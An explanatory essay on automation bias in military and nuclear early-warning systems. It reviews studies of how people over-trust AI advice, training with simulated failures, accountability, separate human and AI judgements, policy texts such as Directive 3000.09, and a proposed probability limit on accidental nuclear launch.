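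People still treated agreement between the assessments as proof that the advice was right. When they could see that the assessments agreed, they overrode wrong advice 25 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent when they saw only the final advice. They also followed correct advice more often (80 percent, up from 71). Seeing that the assessments disagreed made almost no difference. Explanations raised overall accuracy slightly by making people more willing to follow an AI that was usually right, but did not help them spot its errors.

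Both assessments came from the same AI model, much as a satellite alert and a radar alert can pass through the same faulty computer. A screen that displayed "two sources agree" could therefore make an officer less likely to catch a shared fault. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict means for the system's reliability. To explain that accurately, someone would first have to measure how often the machine is wrong when signals conflict.

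### Prompts that force reflection

Software can ask people to write down why the machine might be wrong, but the evidence that this makes them more careful is disappointing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a trial with 150 people who talked to a chatbot that sometimes steered them towards poor choices, such as a worse and more expensive hotel. With no protection, people followed its steering 72 percent of the time. A short warning at the right moment reduced this to 54 percent. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63 percent, which was not significantly different from either of the others.

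*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a reflection exercise with physicians. Those who used it thought it had helped, but their diagnoses were no more accurate than those of physicians who did not. With about 30 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, but it does suggest that extra effort adds less than designers might hope.

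People can also get used to a prompt. An officer who writes "checked radar, no anomalies" on 300 quiet nights may write it on the next without looking. Drivers can ignore alerts too. Kahn and colleagues recount that the driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot had ignored several warnings to keep hands on the wheel. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made alerts more prominent and could suspend the feature if a driver kept ignoring them. American regulators began investigating the update four months later.

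Warnings are most useful when they are rare and justified, but that requires a second system that can tell when the first is likely to be wrong. In *AI Watchdog*, the second system agreed with the researchers' classifications 92 percent of the time during selection but only about 80 percent during the trial. Users may also come to trust the absence of a warning, which would create a new source of omission errors.

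### Practising with failures

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Even so, some kinds of training have reduced particular errors.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that set off no alarm, while the others were only told this might happen. The first group later watched the alarms more critically and made fewer omission errors (missing faults the system failed to flag). They were no better at avoiding commission errors (accepting a wrong diagnosis). In earlier research, explaining automation bias to students had reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

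People seem to learn to catch only the kinds of failure they practise. An officer would therefore need exercises in which no alarm sounds during an attack, the computer displays an attack that isn't happening, or a fluent summary leaves out the one report that matters. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that a failure affects people's behaviour more than a run of successes does. This is encouraging for such exercises, but it also means that a badly planned one could make people distrust a good machine.

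Suppose a real warning computer is wrong in one output out of 1,000. Instructors can't wait for 1,000 outputs, so they make it fail in one exercise out of three. Officers may then learn to look for failures, which is the purpose, or they may come to believe the real computer is wrong a third of the time. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling officers the real failure rate and mixing failures into routine shifts. But putting false signals into a live warning system is dangerous, as Americans discovered in 1979 when a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's screens. The exercises need a separate system that looks the same and cannot send messages outside the room.

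Software updates can make old training misleading. Kahn and colleagues describe how Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 Max to keep the aircraft stable, but didn't explain the change well to pilots. Two crashes followed, in which pilots did not respond to the software's errors as Boeing had assumed they would. A warning centre could require officers to requalify after every significant update, including practice with errors the old version didn't make.

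In one study, West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians of a similar age. Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* that training against automation bias "could be effective". The study supports only that tentative claim, because it compared two existing groups and did not test a course.

### What changed after Patriot

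After the US Army's Patriot system was involved in the shootdowns of 2003, the Defense Science Board called for giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training. John Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory recommended rethinking the operators' role and training them to supervise the automation rather than drilling them to follow it.

These recommendations address what went wrong, but each could fail on its own. Taking Patriot out of automatic mode would not have been enough, because in some of the incidents a person had confirmed the shot. Allowing automatic fire only against ballistic missiles would not have saved the F/A-18, because Patriot crews had mistaken it for a ballistic missile. A better picture of nearby air traffic would have given a sceptical operator something to check, but an operator trained only in drills might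 not have used it.

It is much harder to establish how much the training improved than what the reviewers recommended. Mistaken shots at friendly aircraft are so rare that a few years without one would not prove the training had improved. The Army could get better evidence by giving crews in simulators the 2003 tracks mixed with real missile tracks, and counting both the friendly aircraft they shot and the missiles they let through. It would have to repeat the test as trained soldiers moved to other posts and new ones replaced them.

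Kahn and colleagues conclude more broadly that organisations should regularly review their policies as technology and goals change. Patriot's automatic default made sense against a barrage of ballistic missiles, but much less when many allied aircraft were flying.

### Making people answer for their checking

People may check more carefully if they expect to explain their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with students doing the simulated flying task. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than students who were not accountable. The effect depended on what the students were accountable for. An officer who has to explain only slow responses has a reason to check less.

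Accountability had a weaker effect among professionals. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling airline pilots that they would be held accountable made no significant difference. However, pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. A sense of responsibility may protect against automation bias, or careful pilots may just tend to feel responsible.

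Rewards can also change whether people consult a machine. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people sought the AI's advice less when accuracy earned them money. An organisation that rewards accuracy so that staff will use a good system carefully might find that they avoid it instead.

Cummings warns that a computer system may reduce users' sense that they are morally responsible for what happens. Supervisors can also weaken accountability unintentionally through the incentives they set. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) cites an anonymous Israeli source in *+972 Magazine* who complained that superiors judged the targeting staff by how many targets they generated. By that measure, an analyst who spends an hour finding a mistake looks less productive than one who approves 50 targets without reading them.

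A fairer system would judge officers by the evidence they had and the steps they took. It would protect an officer who reported "unknown" after a proper check, even if the attack turned out to be real.

### Separate judgements and time to make them

An organisation can also withhold the machine's answer until people have given their own. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice breaks the tie.

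Berger and colleagues simulated this arrangement by recombining over 41,000 judgements from ten existing datasets, which covered tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

Separate judgements did better than ordinary advice overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases, but they have a serious weakness for military use. They beat ordinary advice by about 10 points when the AI was right and did about 12 points worse when it was wrong. Tie-breakers rejected wrong AI answers only 47 percent of the time, whereas people who disagreed with the AI's wrong advice stuck to their own answer 80 percent of the time.

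The few cases in which the machine is wrong matter far more in a nuclear warning centre. The centre could use the same separation but treat any disagreement between the person and the machine as "unconfirmed" and refer it to a team with different sensors. That would stop a tie-breaker from turning a false alarm into a confirmed attack, but it would also delay some real warnings. It would not catch errors that the person and the machine shared. A second team helps only if it has its own data and doesn't defer to the first.

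All these checks take time, which commanders who expect them must provide. If software proposes 100 targets a day and a proper review takes an hour, the reviews need 100 hours, or 13 analysts working eight hours each. A commander with four analysts can either approve about 32 targets a day or accept that most reviews will take minutes. Setting the limit in advance makes that choice visible. Similarly, for individual decisions, Amoroso and colleagues propose software that deliberately slows people down before the most serious ones. Commanders under pressure can remove such delays, so the rule would need to specify who may do so and require a record of the reason.

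### What the rules require

Governments' rules mostly cover whether a person takes part in a decision, with much less on whether that person is in a position to judge well. The relevant texts include the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the Political Declaration on military AI, the statement by Biden and Xi, the American defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 and the drafts from UN talks on autonomous weapons.

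| Text | Legal force | What it requires | Quality of human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Binds the Pentagon | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force | Partly, through training, testing and understandable displays |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Not binding | Training for people who use or approve military AI | Yes, it names automation bias, but sets no standard |
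| Biden-Xi statement (2024) | Not binding | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence act for 2025 | Statement of national policy | AI should not compromise the principle that people act to carry out a president's nuclear decision | No |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No rules yet | Experts are to draft rules within two years | Draft text mentions automation bias |

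Besides its well-known phrase about human judgement, Directive 3000.09 requires that operators' displays be understandable and show what the system is doing, and that training cover the system's limits in realistic conditions. The directive covers only weapons, so these requirements do not protect an analyst who reads a chatbot's summary. The revision ordered in June 2026 may change the details.

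The training clause in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is its most direct response to automation bias. It asks states to train people to understand what a system can and can't do, make judgements that fit the context, and reduce the risk of automation bias. It doesn't specify how much training is enough, so a government could comply with an hour of slides or with months of exercises in which the system fails. The first version, in February 2023, also called for human control over actions critical to informing and executing decisions about nuclear weapons use, but the version that states endorsed that November left this out.

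The nuclear commitments differ in how much of the process they cover. In Lima, Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Saltini and Pan, 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). A president could satisfy that commitment while basing the decision on one false machine-written summary. The 2022 American nuclear policy review, quoted by Horowitz, promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and intelligence, but an officer who approved every alarm without reading it would still count as a human in the loop. The 2025 act mainly protects the final stage, when people carry out the order.

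At UN talks in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat (2026), in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, reported that the governments left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that the draft text already referred to automation bias. Rules about autonomous weapons might not cover software that only gives advice.

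Amoroso and colleagues want a treaty to require that decision-makers be able to assess whether the machine's conclusions are true, form a considered judgement about its advice, and foresee the likely effects of acting on it. This describes the quality of judgement much better than "human in the loop" does. An inspector would have trouble verifying it, though, because they could check whether an officer had a second screen but not whether the officer thought about the information on it.

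Kahn objects to requiring human control everywhere, because people sometimes make a good system worse. US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick when a catapult launches an F/A-18 from a carrier, because the computer sets the correct angle and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy can establish this because it launches aircraft frequently. There is no comparable record of nuclear attacks, so the case for taking people out of nuclear warning is much weaker.

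### A limit on the chance of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan argue that governments should set a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear launch, and suggest one in 10 million a year as an example. A country could use any mixture of people and machines that stayed below the limit. They borrow the approach from civil nuclear power. In 1986, American regulators adopted a benchmark that accidents should cause a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. The regulators illustrate rules that set a result but leave the method open with the example of a parachute that must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a rip-cord or an automatic device.

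No government could show from its record that it met a limit of a one-in-10-million chance of accidental launch per year. If nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, the highest failure rate compatible with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3/*n*. A government would therefore need about 30 million years without an accidental launch to show that it met the limit.

Saltini and Pan would instead use an event tree, which breaks an accident into steps and estimates the chance of each. Their example starts with an AI that invents threat data. Other systems may correct the data, and if they don't, officers may catch the error by checking the original sensors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one serious false warning a year. Automatic checks miss one in 1,000, officers accept one in 100 of those, and leaders launch in response to one in 100 of the warnings they receive:

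1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001 a year

That is exactly one in 10 million. But if officers trust the automatic checks half the time, the chance that they accept a false warning rises from 1 percent to 50.5 percent, and the risk of an accidental launch rises about fiftyfold, to one in 200,000 a year. Automation bias at a single step could therefore determine whether a country meets the limit.

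The failure rate of each step is also hard to measure. By the same rule, engineers would need about 3,000 tests without a miss to support the figure for the automatic checks. Officers would need about 300 exercises without a mistake. Leaders would need the same number, but they seldom have time for even one. Even then, multiplying the rates would be valid only if a warning that fooled the machines was no more likely than others to fool the people. Testing the whole chain without that assumption would take about 30 million realistic false warnings.

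Saltini and Pan accept that these methods have trouble with human behaviour, organisations and safety culture, and that governments may be unable to quantify the risk or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

The proposed limit on each country's risk of accidental launch is more convincing as a way to find weak points than as a certificate of safety. A government under pressure to meet the limit could choose optimistic figures for the steps nobody can test, and rivals could not check those figures without seeing its most secret systems. If nine nuclear-armed countries each had a risk exactly at the limit, the combined chance of an accidental launch would be about one in 11,000 a century, which is reassuring only if the estimates are right.

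Part of Saltini and Pan's broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, is easier to test. Suppose officers accept 10 percent of false warnings without a new AI display and 20 percent with it. About 200 exercises with the display and 200 without it would probably be enough to detect the difference. That result would be a good reason to reject the display, although it would not give the probability of nuclear war.

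### When checks cost too much time

Critics of extra checks argue that a country under attack may not have time for them. Amoroso and colleagues show that this problem also affects the case for AI, because somebody has to verify what the software reports, and that can use up the time supporters expect it to save. If AI cut an assessment from six minutes to two and verification took another five, leaders would have a minute less than before. Officers could avoid some of this delay by examining the raw sensor data while the software was still working, which would also keep their judgement independent of the software's.

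A check can also reject a real warning. Suppose one check accepts 10 percent of false warnings and 95 percent of real ones. If a warning has to pass two such independent checks, only 1 percent of false warnings and about 90 percent of real ones will pass. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common real attacks are.

Suppose a country has one serious false warning a year and suffers a nuclear attack once in 1,000 years. The second check would stop about 1,900 false warnings for every real one it rejected. It would do more harm than good only if the government considered missing an attack more than about 1,900 times as bad as believing a false warning. On a ship in battle, there might be ten real missiles for every friendly aircraft that looks like one. The same check would then let through about five missiles for each mistaken shot it prevented, and the crew might reasonably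 do without it.

If a rule allowed a country to respond only after radar had confirmed an attack, an enemy would have a strong reason to jam or destroy the radars first. The rule would need to specify what happens when a sensor stops providing data, without treating lost data as proof of an attack.

Governments can reduce the conflict by separating reversible steps from irreversible ones. They can recall bombers but not missiles, so bombers can take off during a check and return if the warning proves false. Even reversible steps carry some danger in a crisis, because the other side's warning officers will see the bombers take off and have to decide what the takeoff means.
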